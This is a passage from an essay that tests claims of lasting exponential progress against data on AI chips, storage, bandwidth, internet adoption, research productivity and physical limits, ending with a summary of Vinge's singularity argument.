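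AI has become cheaper much faster than the chips that run it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, fell by a factor of five to ten each year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the 49% annual gain from chips would account for only a sixth to a quarter of this fall. Better software and competition between sellers presumably account for much of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on costlier models, so the best performance can stay expensive even as last year's level becomes cheap.

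### Buying more of it

The growth of AI training looks like the most dramatic exponential in computing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has also grown 3.5-fold a year, so the computation a dollar buys has increased by only about 43% a year.

At these rates, training computation grows by a factor of about 15,600 over six years. Cheaper computation contributes a factor of 8.5 and larger budgets a factor of about 1,840. If AI companies had kept spending the same amount on each training run, the increase would have been less than a thousandth as large.

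Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 into three factors. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, companies used 1.69 times as many, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. These factors multiply to about 3.6, somewhat below the measured growth of 4.17, because the data for each factor are missing for different models. In logarithmic terms, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for just over a quarter. The new chips also cost more, so their speed does not necessarily make computing cheaper.

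Companies will soon be unable to increase training computation by lengthening runs. A company that trains one model for years ends up using old chips and methods, and would do better to start later with new ones. Epoch AI puts the practical limit at about nine months and expects frontier models to reach it around 2027. Training computation would then grow more slowly unless companies added chips even faster.

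The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. A study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, which Human Progress quotes, found that the performance of the leading systems also grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their hardware cost and power requirements doubled annually. This growth shows how much investors will pay for computation, but it is poor evidence for Deloitte's claim that computation itself is becoming abundant.

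### Storage and the memory shortage

Of the three Shift Index series, storage has slowed the most. The anonymous website Cost of Computing gives a price of 1.5 cents per gigabyte in 2024, half of Deloitte's figure for 2012. At the old rate, the price would have halved more than eight times in those twelve years. The website is a weak source, but the backup company Backblaze, which buys hard drives by the thousand, reported something similar. It paid about 11 cents per gigabyte in 2009 and 1.4 cents in 2022, so its price halved every four to five years.

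Engineers had noticed the slowdown long before. The price of a gigabyte on a hard disk depends mainly on how many bits fit on each square inch, since the cost of the disk surface changes little. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, by Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn of IBM, compares storage technologies against Moore's law, taken as density growth of 41% a year. Density was growing by 33% a year in flash memory and 25% in magnetic tape, with no sign of slowing in either. In hard disks, growth had fallen to 14% a year, a doubling time of more than five years. Disks store each bit in a cluster of magnetic grains, and grains that are too small lose their magnetization through ordinary heat, so shrinking the grains further becomes increasingly difficult.

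Flash drives partly took over from disks, as a defender of lasting acceleration would predict. Consumer models fell from roughly a dollar per gigabyte in 2012 to around five cents in 2023, halving every two and a half years. Yet flash remained several times more expensive than disk, so it replaced disks in laptops but not where people needed to store a lot of data cheaply, and it did not restore the earlier rate of decline in storage prices.

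Then memory prices rose. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking layers of DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as standard DRAM. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* identifies this memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor as the bottleneck in AI chip production in 2025. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the world's DRAM, and they moved production towards AI customers, who paid more.

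Reuters reported in November 2025 that Samsung had raised the price of some memory chips by up to 60% since September. A 32-gigabyte server module rose from $149 to $239. In early 2026 the market-research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for standard DRAM to nearly double in one quarter and flash prices to rise by more than half. Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand.

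A shortage is different from a technical limit. Memory prices also rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, then collapsed when new factories opened, and the same could happen again. The shortage still fits poorly with the argument that computing, storage and bandwidth all get cheaper together and reinforce one another, because in this case the rapid growth of AI made other computers more expensive.

### Internet users

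Computers became influential partly because so many people connected them to one another. Connectivity can grow in several ways, and only growth in the number of users has an obvious ceiling.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports that this is 76% of the world's population, up from 74% in 2025. According to ITU figures in ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026), about 15% of people were online in 2005, and the share passed 25% in 2009 and 50% in 2019.

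These figures fit an S-curve reasonably well. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of people online to people offline should grow exponentially. It was 0.18 in 2005, 0.33 in 2009, 1 in 2019 and 3.2 in 2026, so it grew by about 17%, 12% and 18% a year in the three intervals. The number of users grew by only 3.3% in 2025, according to ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025). It could rise by about a third if everyone alive went online, but it cannot double unless the population grows.

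The remaining quarter of humanity will probably come online slowly. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income ones, where many people cannot afford a connection. Year-to-year changes are hard to interpret because the ITU revises its estimates heavily. Its 2025 edition put the low-income share at only 23%. Still, the technology executives whom Deloitte cited in 2013 were clearly too optimistic. They expected everyone on Earth to be connected by the end of the decade, but only about half were.

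### Traffic and bandwidth

Traffic, the amount of data that people and machines send, has no such ceiling. It is still growing exponentially, but much more slowly than it once did. In the late 1990s Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs estimated that American internet traffic was doubling about once a year. The ITU puts traffic in 2025 at 7.3 zettabytes (trillion gigabytes) on fixed networks and 1.5 zettabytes on mobile networks. Since 2021 fixed traffic has grown by 16% a year and mobile traffic by 19%. At those rates, fixed traffic doubles in nearly five years and mobile traffic in about four.

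Growth in international bandwidth, the capacity of the links between countries, has slowed more recently. According to Data Centre Solutions' *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps*, bandwidth reached 997 terabits per second in 2022, after four years of growth at 29% a year. Brodsky (2026), in *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*, reports growth of 23% a year since then, which lengthens the doubling time from 2.7 to 3.3 years. Brodsky, an analyst at the research firm TeleGeography, describes the pace as having levelled out, and his growth rates for 2025 and 2026 are almost the same.

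Growth in international data demand is slowing even when private networks are included. Google, Meta and other large companies now send much of their data over these networks, which grow faster than the public internet, so the public figures understate total demand. The companies also store copies of popular videos close to viewers so that the data need not cross an ocean. TeleGeography put total international demand at more than 6.4 petabits per second in May 2025, over three times the public internet's capacity, but found that this total was also growing at "a slower and slower rate".

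Traffic growth differs widely between individual networks. Techzine's *AMS-IX processed over 35 exabytes of data in 2025* reports growth of only 4% that year at the Amsterdam exchange, where networks hand traffic to one another, and 6% at its larger rival in Frankfurt. Traffic across all the Frankfurt operator's exchanges worldwide grew by about 16%. Arelion's *A connectivity milestone* reports faster growth on the company's backbone, where traffic took thirty years to reach 100 terabits per second and only two and a half more to reach 200. Steady exponential growth would produce a similar contrast at any date, as it would the supposed knee of the curve, so the comparison does not by itself show acceleration.

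AI could change the trend. Brodsky cites the network-software company AppLogic, which measured 90% growth in AI traffic on fixed networks in 2025. AI traffic was still negligible compared with video and social media, and the operators TeleGeography interviewed had not seen a surge.

The capacity of leading undersea cables has grown at a nearly constant rate. In a comparison by the Progressive Policy Institute (2026), Pacific Crossing carried 640 gigabits per second in 2000, Unity carried about 7.7 terabits in 2010, and Anjana, which was due to open between Spain and South Carolina in autumn 2026, can carry 480 terabits. Capacity doubled every 2.8 years in the first interval and every 2.7 years in the second. Three cables are a small sample, but they suggest that the slower growth of traffic comes more from demand than from any failure of fibre-optic engineering.

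### The price and speed of a connection

Deloitte's series for the price of bandwidth has no direct continuation. The nearest substitute is the price of IP transit, the price a network pays a larger network to carry its data to the rest of the internet. *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau, 2026) puts the lowest current price at three cents per Mbps a month, or $30 for 1,000 Mbps. This is higher than Deloitte's $23 for 2012, even though transit prices have fallen substantially since then, so the two series must measure different things. Only their rates of decline are worth comparing, and only roughly.

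Transit prices have fallen more slowly than the prices Deloitte reported. According to TeleGeography, the price of a 100-gigabit-per-second connection fell 25% a year from 2019 to 2022 and 17% a year from 2023 to 2026, so the halving time rose from 2.4 to 3.7 years. Prices fell only 11% to 13% a year in London, New York and Singapore, where they were already low, but 35% a year in Mumbai, where new cables have increased competition. Some of the global decline therefore comes from expensive places catching up, and that part will end once they have caught up.

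Households rarely see their monthly bills fall, because providers tend to offer more speed for a similar price. The Free State Foundation's *USTelecom's 2026 Broadband Pricing Report Sings a Familiar Refrain* (2026) reports that inflation-adjusted prices for the most popular American plans dropped by 6% while speeds rose. USTelecom is an industry association, and Telecompetitor cites a different survey, from the Benton Institute, in which fibre plans became 12.8% more expensive and cable prices did not change.

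In 1998 the web-usability consultant Jakob Nielsen proposed that a high-end home user's connection speed grows by 50% a year. People then expected computing power to grow by 60% a year, so Nielsen concluded that bandwidth would remain the bottleneck. His series begins with the modem he used in 1984, which carried 300 bits per second. Growing by 50% a year for 42 years, that speed would increase about 25 million times, to 7.5 gigabits per second in 2026. Several American companies sell home connections of between 5 and 10 gigabits per second, so Nielsen's law has held up very well for the fastest service on offer.

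It holds less well for typical users. The speed-testing company Ookla's global median speed for fixed connections rose from a little under 60 Mbps in late 2021 to about 100 Mbps in 2025, an increase of roughly 15% to 20% a year. Few households buy the fastest plans, presumably because a film streams well at 25 Mbps. In this way, exponential growth can lose its importance before it reaches any technical limit.

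Network delay has almost stopped improving. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes at least 56 milliseconds to go from New York to London and back. The fastest cable has taken just under 59 milliseconds since 2015. Trading firms rent space next to stock exchanges' computers because shortening the distance is the only way left to reduce delay by much.

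### What a larger network is worth

People who expect connectivity to transform society often appeal to Metcalfe's law, named after Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for connecting computers. Under the law, a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users. A network of n users contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 users form 45 pairs and 100 users form 4,950. If every pair is worth the same, ten times as many users make the network about a hundred times as valuable.

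Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly objected in 2005 that not all pairs of users are equally valuable. Most people talk often to a few others, occasionally to some more, and never to almost everyone else. If a user's most valuable contact in a network of n users is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, the total for that user is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is roughly the natural logarithm of n. The value of the whole network is then proportional to n log n.

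| Growth in users | Value if n² | Value if n log n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 1 billion | × 1,000,000 | × 1,500 |
| 1 billion to 6.3 billion (about 2005 to 2026) | × 40 | × 6.9 |
| 6.3 billion to 8.3 billion (everyone online) | × 1.7 | × 1.3 |

Odlyzko and Tilly also asked how companies would behave if Metcalfe were right. Suppose a network with nine million users connects to one with one million. Under the n² rule, each of the nine million gains one million possible contacts and each of the one million gains nine million, so the two networks gain equally. Companies should therefore be eager to connect their networks on equal terms. In practice, companies with large networks often refused to connect with small ones or charged them for it. The n log n rule predicts this, because the smaller network gains about 2.4 times as much as the larger one.

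The evidence on the actual value of networks is mixed. In 2015 Xing-Zhou Zhang, Jing-Jie Liu and Zhi-Wei Xu found that the revenues of Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent fitted n² better than n log n. But both companies also learned to earn more from each user over the period studied, for example by selling better-targeted advertising. This would make revenue grow faster than n log n even if Odlyzko and Tilly were right about networks. Odlyzko and Tilly's assumption about contacts is also only a plausible guess. The argument against treating all pairs as equal is much stronger than the argument for any particular formula to replace n².

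The choice between the two formulas matters less for the internet's future than it did when users were multiplying a thousandfold and the formulas gave very different answers. Three quarters of humanity is now online, so even under Metcalfe's law, new human users could raise the network's value by only about 70%. Further growth has to come from what people do with their connections, or from machines that use the network independently.

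### Which exponentials have held

| Measure | Earlier doubling or halving time | Most recent figure | State of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per transistor | 1.7 years (1992–2012) | Manufacturing cost roughly flat since 28 nm | Levelling off |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.7 years (2016–2025) | 1.7 years (2023–2025) | Still exponential |
| AI training computation | 5.2 months (since 2020) | No separate recent figure | Still exponential, mainly through spending |
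| Price of disk storage | 1.4 years (1992–2012) | 4 to 5 years (2009–2022) | Much slower |
| Price of bandwidth | 2.3 years (1999–2012) | 3.7 years (transit, 2023–2026) | Slower |
| International bandwidth | 2.7 years (2018–2022) | 3.3 years (2022–2026) | Slower, now steady |
| Fastest home connections | 1.7 years (Nielsen's law) | Close to the predicted speed | Still exponential |
| Share of people online | 15% to 50% (2005–2019) | 76% (2026) | Levelling off |

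Deloitte's statement that core digital technologies showed no sign of slowing was already doubtful for transistors and hard disks when it appeared in 2013. Longer doubling times in storage and bandwidth are also evidence against the modest claim that no plateau is in sight. Slower growth can still be fast, since a price that halves every four years falls by more than 80% in a decade, which is faster than the price of electricity ever fell for long. But the case for undiminished exponential progress in performance per dollar now depends heavily on AI chips, a single product with three years of good sales data and one dominant seller.

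## What keeps exponential growth going, and how long it could last

The computation AI chips deliver per dollar may still be doubling every 1.7 years, but each doubling requires new work. Manufacturers have hired more engineers and built more expensive factories to sustain this pace. How long exponential progress can last depends first on whether this effort can keep growing, and eventually on how much energy, matter and computation the laws of physics allow.

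### The idea production equation

Growth economists describe technical progress with the idea production equation:

dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it improves in a year. S is research effort, for example the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

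The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects the search for more. If φ is positive, old discoveries help researchers make new ones, as computers help engineers design computers. If it is negative, new discoveries get harder to make because people made the easy ones first. If it is zero, the two effects cancel out.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · S^λ · A^(φ−1). If φ is exactly 1, A drops out, and a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth for ever. Paul Romer's well-known growth model of 1990 works this way. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, unless S rises enough to make up for it. Growth then stays steady only when

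growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of S) / (1 − φ)

If λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, for example, a research force that grows by 2% a year supports technical progress of 4% a year. Past discoveries help here because φ is positive, but not enough to sustain that growth rate unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

A fixed number of researchers could go on improving technology indefinitely, but the improvement would no longer be exponential. With S constant, the equation reduces to Sandberg's X′ = gX^φ, and each doubling of technology takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the last, or about 1.4 times if φ is 0.5.

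In 1995 the economist Charles Jones gave the main reason for thinking that φ is below 1. The number of researchers in rich countries had multiplied since the Second World War, so in Romer's model growth should have sped up several times over, but it had not.

### Eighteen times the effort

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this on individual technologies. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

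Measuring research productivity for single products is important because it can fall across the whole economy without falling for any one product. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product gets as much research as before and may improve at the same rate, even though the total number of researchers has risen.

Moore's law is a good test, since chip density doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014. Bloom and colleagues (2019, *Online Appendix*) estimated the effort behind it from the research spending of more than 35 companies. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they counted only part of that spending, based on the share of each firm's patents that concerned semiconductors. They found that a doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

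An eighteenfold increase over 43 years is 7% a year, so research effort doubled about every ten years while chip density doubled every two. If λ is 1, these rates give a φ of about 0.8. If the companies had kept their research effort constant, each doubling would have taken about 15% longer than the one before, and ten doublings would have taken about 43 years instead of 20.

Bloom and colleagues found similar declines elsewhere. American crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research spending on crops grew much faster. Research by drug companies rose ninefold after 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Their research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was down by a factor of five. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has to grow by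 about 3% to raise technology by 1%.

Their abstract says that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look". This is slightly too strong, since research productivity for cotton rose on one of their two measures. But the general result does seem to hold in other countries. In a follow-up cited by Nintil, a blog on science and growth, Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund found falling research productivity in China and Germany too.

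### How much the evidence proves

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd standard. It argues that computer chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so nobody should be surprised that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as it did then (the published paper's figure is 18). On the more conservative assumption that density doubled every two years, chips were about three million times as dense in 2014 as in 1971. A doubling in 2014 therefore added about three million times as many transistors per square millimetre as one in 1971. With 18 times as many researchers, that is about 165,000 times as many added per researcher.

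This is a good objection to the paper's title, but it doesn't support the case for continued exponential growth. That case depends on percentage growth, and by that measure each researcher achieved much less.

The measurements are also open to doubt. As colleges admitted more people, the average graduate may have become less able, in which case graduate wages understate how much the price of talent has risen. Bloom and colleagues reran their calculations with wages growing one percentage point a year faster. This would cut the eighteenfold increase in chip research to about twelvefold, which is still large. Research that served other goals is harder to correct for. Chip companies also work on saving power and designing new kinds of processor, and if that share of their work grew, the effort devoted to chip density grew by less than 18 times.

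Total factor productivity, the measure of technology for the whole economy, is worse. It is the part of output that labour and capital do not explain, so it can fall in a recession even when no technology has been lost. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring the two exponents, warns that statistical techniques alone cannot overcome such problems.

Another difficulty is that comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of technology gives only the combination (1 − φ)/λ, not λ and φ separately. If technology grows by 1% when research effort grows by 2.5%, the combination is 2.5. That fits λ = 1 and φ = −1.5, which would mean that ideas are getting harder to find. But it fits λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.5 equally well, which would mean that old ideas help with new ones while researchers mostly get in each other's way.

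The two explanations imply the same technological growth while effort grows steadily, but very different growth if effort stops growing. Each doubling of technology would then take 5.7 times as long as the one before under the first explanation, but only 1.4 times as long under the second.

Other studies support something closer to the second case. *Estimating Idea Production* cites two meta-analyses by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira, who found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers but only weakly diminishing returns to accumulated ideas. However, the estimates vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values from 0.10 to 0.85 for the effect of research effort and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the effect of existing ideas.

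The top value of φ would mean hyperbolic growth even with a fixed number of researchers. That value is hard to believe for the economy as a whole, because growth should have accelerated sharply as the number of researchers rose. Many of these studies also rely on patent counts, although patents vary greatly in value. It seems fairly certain that φ is below 1, but its exact value is uncertain.

### Running out of researchers

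If φ is below 1, exponential progress requires exponential growth in research, which cannot continue indefinitely. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, argued this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). The numbers of scientists and scientific papers had doubled every ten to fifteen years since the seventeenth century, much faster than the population. If this went on for another century, there would be more than two scientists for every person. Price concluded that the growth of science had to follow an S-curve and might already be slowing.

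He also explained why 80% to 90% of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now, which people often take as a sign of exceptional times. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each works for 45, seven in eight of those who ever worked are still working, as was also true in 1750.

Price was right that there is a ceiling, but growth has slowed later than he suspected. Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz (2021) estimate that the number of scientific publications has grown by 4.1% a year over the long run, doubling every 17 years. One reason the slowdown came later is that Price had looked mainly at the West. Since then China has built one of the largest research systems in the world, which raised the ceiling. China can't repeat that expansion, though India and Africa could still add many researchers.

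The number of researchers in the mostly rich countries of the OECD grew 3.4-fold between 1981 and 2015, according to Bloom and colleagues. With China and Russia included, the number grew 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015, or 3.1% a year. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. If that number kept growing at 3.1% a year, it would reach 500 million after about 130 years, or one person in twenty in a world of ten billion, and would equal the entire population after about 230 years.

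The slowdown should begin long before that. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s, and after that the research force can grow only if a larger share of people do research. If technology grows by 1% for every 2.5% increase in effort, as in the example above, a research force that grows by 3% a year supports technical progress of 1.2% a year, and one that grows by 0.5% supports only 0.2%. This forecast assumes that researchers are people. Machines that could do research would change it, which is why they are central to the argument for an intelligence explosion.

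### Energy and waste heat

Physical limits apply no matter how many researchers there are. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, calculated one in *Galactic-Scale Energy*, a 2011 post on his blog Do the Math. American energy use had grown by 2.9% a year since 1650, but Murphy used a lower rate of 2.3% because it conveniently multiplies energy use by about ten every century.

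In the version of this calculation that UC San Diego Today reported, people now use 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. If that use grew tenfold each century, in 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in 1,300 years it would exceed the output of the Sun. After another 1,100 years, it would exceed the output of 100 billion such stars, roughly the whole galaxy.

Well before that, the Earth would overheat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and has an average surface temperature of about 15°C, or 288 kelvin. If people add P terawatts and the greenhouse effect stays the same, the temperature rises to about 288 × (1 + P/122,000)^(1/4) kelvin.

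| Years from now | Energy use (terawatts) | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 15°C |
| 100 | 180 | 15.1°C |
| 200 | 1,800 | 16°C |
| 300 | 18,000 | 25°C |
| 400 | 180,000 | 88°C |
| 410 | 227,000 | 101°C |

The extra warming is about 1°C after two centuries, somewhat less than global warming has already caused, but the oceans boil little more than two centuries after that. This warming has nothing to do with carbon dioxide, and Murphy notes in Resilience's *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011) that any energy technology leads to the same result if growth continues at this pace. Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but energy demand would exceed the available sunlight at about the same time.

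Even at a slower rate of 1.5% a year, energy use would grow tenfold in 155 years, and the Earth would reach the boiling point after about 630 years. Moving industry into space would avoid heating the Earth, but growth could continue only until demand exceeded the Sun's output. Beyond that, the speed of light limits growth, because the volume a civilization can reach increases at most with the cube of time. Between year 1,000 and year 2,000 of its expansion, that volume would increase at most eightfold, while energy use at Murphy's rate would increase ten billion times.

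Murphy argues that growth in energy use has to stop, not that the oceans will boil. In America it largely has stopped. In an update posted alongside Do the Math's *Personal Energy Cubes*, he acknowledged an "obvious departure from exponential growth in recent decades". America used slightly less energy in 2023 than in 2000, while its economy grew by about 60%. Economic growth can therefore continue for a time without more energy, but it is unclear how far this can go.

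In Murphy's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dialogue published on Do the Math, an economist doubts that energy will ever limit growth. The physicist replies that if energy use stayed fixed while the economy kept growing, spending on energy would shrink towards nothing as a share of income, until one rich person could buy the whole supply and bring everyone else to a standstill. He considers this absurd, so he concludes that energy must keep some minimum share of the economy and that growth must stop once efficiency can't improve any further.

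The argument does show that a vital resource can't be both scarce and almost free, but it doesn't show how small the resource's share of the economy can get. Farming makes up about 1% of the American economy, although everyone would starve without it, and nobody has cornered the food supply. If energy's share can also fall that far, economic growth could outlast growth in energy use by a century or more.

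### More economies than atoms

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument about matter in *Limits to growth* (2009), and Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his figures. If the world economy doubled every 15 years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years, but the galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. Output would have grown 10^70-fold after about 3,500 years.

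Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, repeated the calculation with growth of 2% a year, which is closer to what the richest countries manage. After 8,200 years, the economy would be 1.02^8,200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. Karnofsky estimated that the galaxy contains at most 5.4 × 10^69 atoms by dividing a high figure for its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest there is. The economy would then have to produce about six times the world's entire present output from every atom in the galaxy.

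Errors in these estimates hardly affect the date. If the galaxy held a thousand times as many atoms, growth at 2% a year could continue only 350 years longer. Unenumerated (2009), a blog post written in reply to Hanson, objects to counting atoms and looks for more "room at the bottom", meaning ways to store more information or more minds in the same matter. But making each atom 10^20 times as useful would postpone the limit by only about 2,300 years.

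A more serious objection is that economic growth doesn't have to use more of anything. Replying to Hanson on Econlib (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that "economics is about value, not matter". If people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, he asked, why couldn't everyone preside over a simulated utopia that improves by 1% or even 10% a year for ever?

Caplan is right that nature offers plenty of variety. A string of 233 bits has more possible arrangements than the galaxy has atoms, so people need not run out of new songs or virtual worlds. But for exponential growth to continue, people would also have to keep valuing new arrangements enormously more than old ones.

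Hanson doubts that they would. If a virtual life were worth trillions of times as much as a good ordinary one, a sensible person should prefer a tiny chance of it to a near-certain improvement in the real world, but few people would. The test is somewhat unfair, though, because people also refuse bets like this over money, since nobody expects a trillion dollars to make them a million times as happy as a million dollars would.

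In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky also answered readers who thought creativity could raise the quality of life without limit. An economy 3 × 10^70 times the present size shows the difficulty with this view. If the population stayed at eight billion, the average income would be worth about 4 × 10^60 times everything the world now produces in a year. Nobody could spend such an income on houses, meals or anything else made of atoms, because the price of matter would rise along with incomes.

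Statisticians could still record growth of 2% a year, since they compare each year's output with the previous year's at current prices. They would have to find that people valued each year's virtual goods 2% more than the last year's, for 8,200 years in a row. This is physically possible, but the figure would measure only how people felt about their entertainment, and it would be little evidence of the technological change that the argument for lasting acceleration describes.

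Karnofsky's more modest conclusion seems right. There can be at most about 82 more centuries of growth at today's rate, unless the economy shrinks at some point. If civilization lasts much longer than that, growth will be much slower for nearly all of its history, and the last two hundred years will have been an exception.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Simulated worlds need computers, and computation has physical limits. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Resetting a bit to 0, whether it held 0 or 1, turns two possible states into one, so the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At absolute temperature T, the computer must therefore give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules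 at room temperature.

Present machines still use far more energy per operation than this limit. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, performs about 1.8 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second and draws about 120 kilowatts, so each operation takes 6.7 × 10^−13 joules. This is 230 million times Landauer's limit for a single bit.

But an ordinary chip erases many bits when it multiplies two numbers, because it passes them through many logic gates, most of which discard information at every step. If each operation erases about a thousand bits, chips could become 230,000 times more efficient before reaching the limit, which is 18 doublings. If engineers somehow reduced the number to one bit, 28 doublings would remain. The energy efficiency of AI chips has lately doubled about every two years, so at that pace they would reach the limit in 36 to 56 years.

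Practical limits will probably come sooner. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) estimated the energy that conventional chips must lose in switching transistors, charging wires and leaking current. Their central estimate was that these chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023. That is fewer than eight doublings, which would take until the late 2030s at the recent pace.

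Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computation can become. Suppose an AI chip costs $10,000 a year to own and $1,500 a year to power. If manufacturers gave the chips away, a dollar would buy nearly eight times as much computation, which is about three doublings. Any further gain would have to come from cheaper electricity or from using less of it per computation.

One way round Landauer's limit is to run the computer colder, because erasing a bit then takes less energy. On Earth the refrigerator uses up the saving, but in deep space, at about 3 kelvin, the limit is a hundred times lower than at room temperature, which allows nearly seven more doublings. Another way is to avoid erasing anything. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle do this by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Such a reversible computer has no fixed minimum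 energy per operation, but it has to run slowly to waste little energy, and nobody has yet built one that competes with ordinary chips.

### Lloyd's ultimate computer

Even a perfectly reversible computer can perform only so many operations a second. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limit using a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, under which a system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules according to E = mc², so it can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Lloyd also estimated that it could store about 10^31 bits in a volume of one litre.

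Nobody could build this machine in any ordinary sense. To reach the limit, it would have to convert all of its mass into energy, so it would resemble a thermonuclear explosion contained in a one-litre box. The calculation only sets an upper limit on the performance of any design.

Nvidia's rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so it performs roughly 1.3 × 10^14 operations a second per kilogram. That is about 122 doublings short of Lloyd's limit, or about 112 if each of the rack's operations counts as a thousand elementary ones. At one doubling every two years, engineers would close the gap in 220 to 240 years. Starting from the computers of 2000, Lloyd similarly found that reaching his limit would take about 250 years at the pace of Moore's law.

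Growth from building more computers would take longer to reach its limit. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. The AI chips in use at the end of 2025 could together perform very roughly 10^30 operations a year. If that annual total doubled every two years, it would exceed Lloyd's estimate for the universe's whole history after about 600 years.

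### What the limits exclude

Deloitte's consultants, Rosa and the boldest believers in lasting acceleration mean different things by "permanent", and physical limits affect their claims differently. The boldest claim, that rapid change will never end, is false if it means exponential growth in a physical quantity. Such growth would reach its limit in about four centuries for energy use on Earth, about two and a half centuries for computation per kilogram, and less than ten thousand years for output made of atoms. Kurzweil calls the resources available to computing "relatively unbounded", but that is true only for a while. These limits don't rule out change that requires no such growth. People could rearrange the same matter indefinitely, and a society with a fixed supply of energy and computers might still replace its art, customs and institutions every generation.

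Rosa could still be right that modern societies need acceleration to stay stable. If so, the limits on energy and matter mean that these societies cannot last in their present form for more than a few centuries, unless the growth they depend on can continue without using more of either.

Physics doesn't rule out the cautious claim that no plateau is in sight. But that claim covers only the next few decades, and the limits that matter over that period would be reached long before those set by the speed of light or the heat of the Sun. Conventional chips may stop becoming more efficient by about 2040, and the supply of human researchers will probably grow more slowly. To support the claim today, one would need to explain what will replace these two sources of growth.

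## Vinge's argument for a singularity

If the supply of human researchers limits technological progress, machines that do research could remove the limit. Vernor Vinge built his case for a singularity on this possibility and presented it in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs four:

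1. Technology can create greater-than-human intelligence by at least one of several routes.
2. Such intelligence will make progress much faster, and will build still more intelligent successors in ever shorter times.
3. Human models of the future stop working at that point.
4. If all this can happen, it will, because competition defeats any attempt to forbid it.

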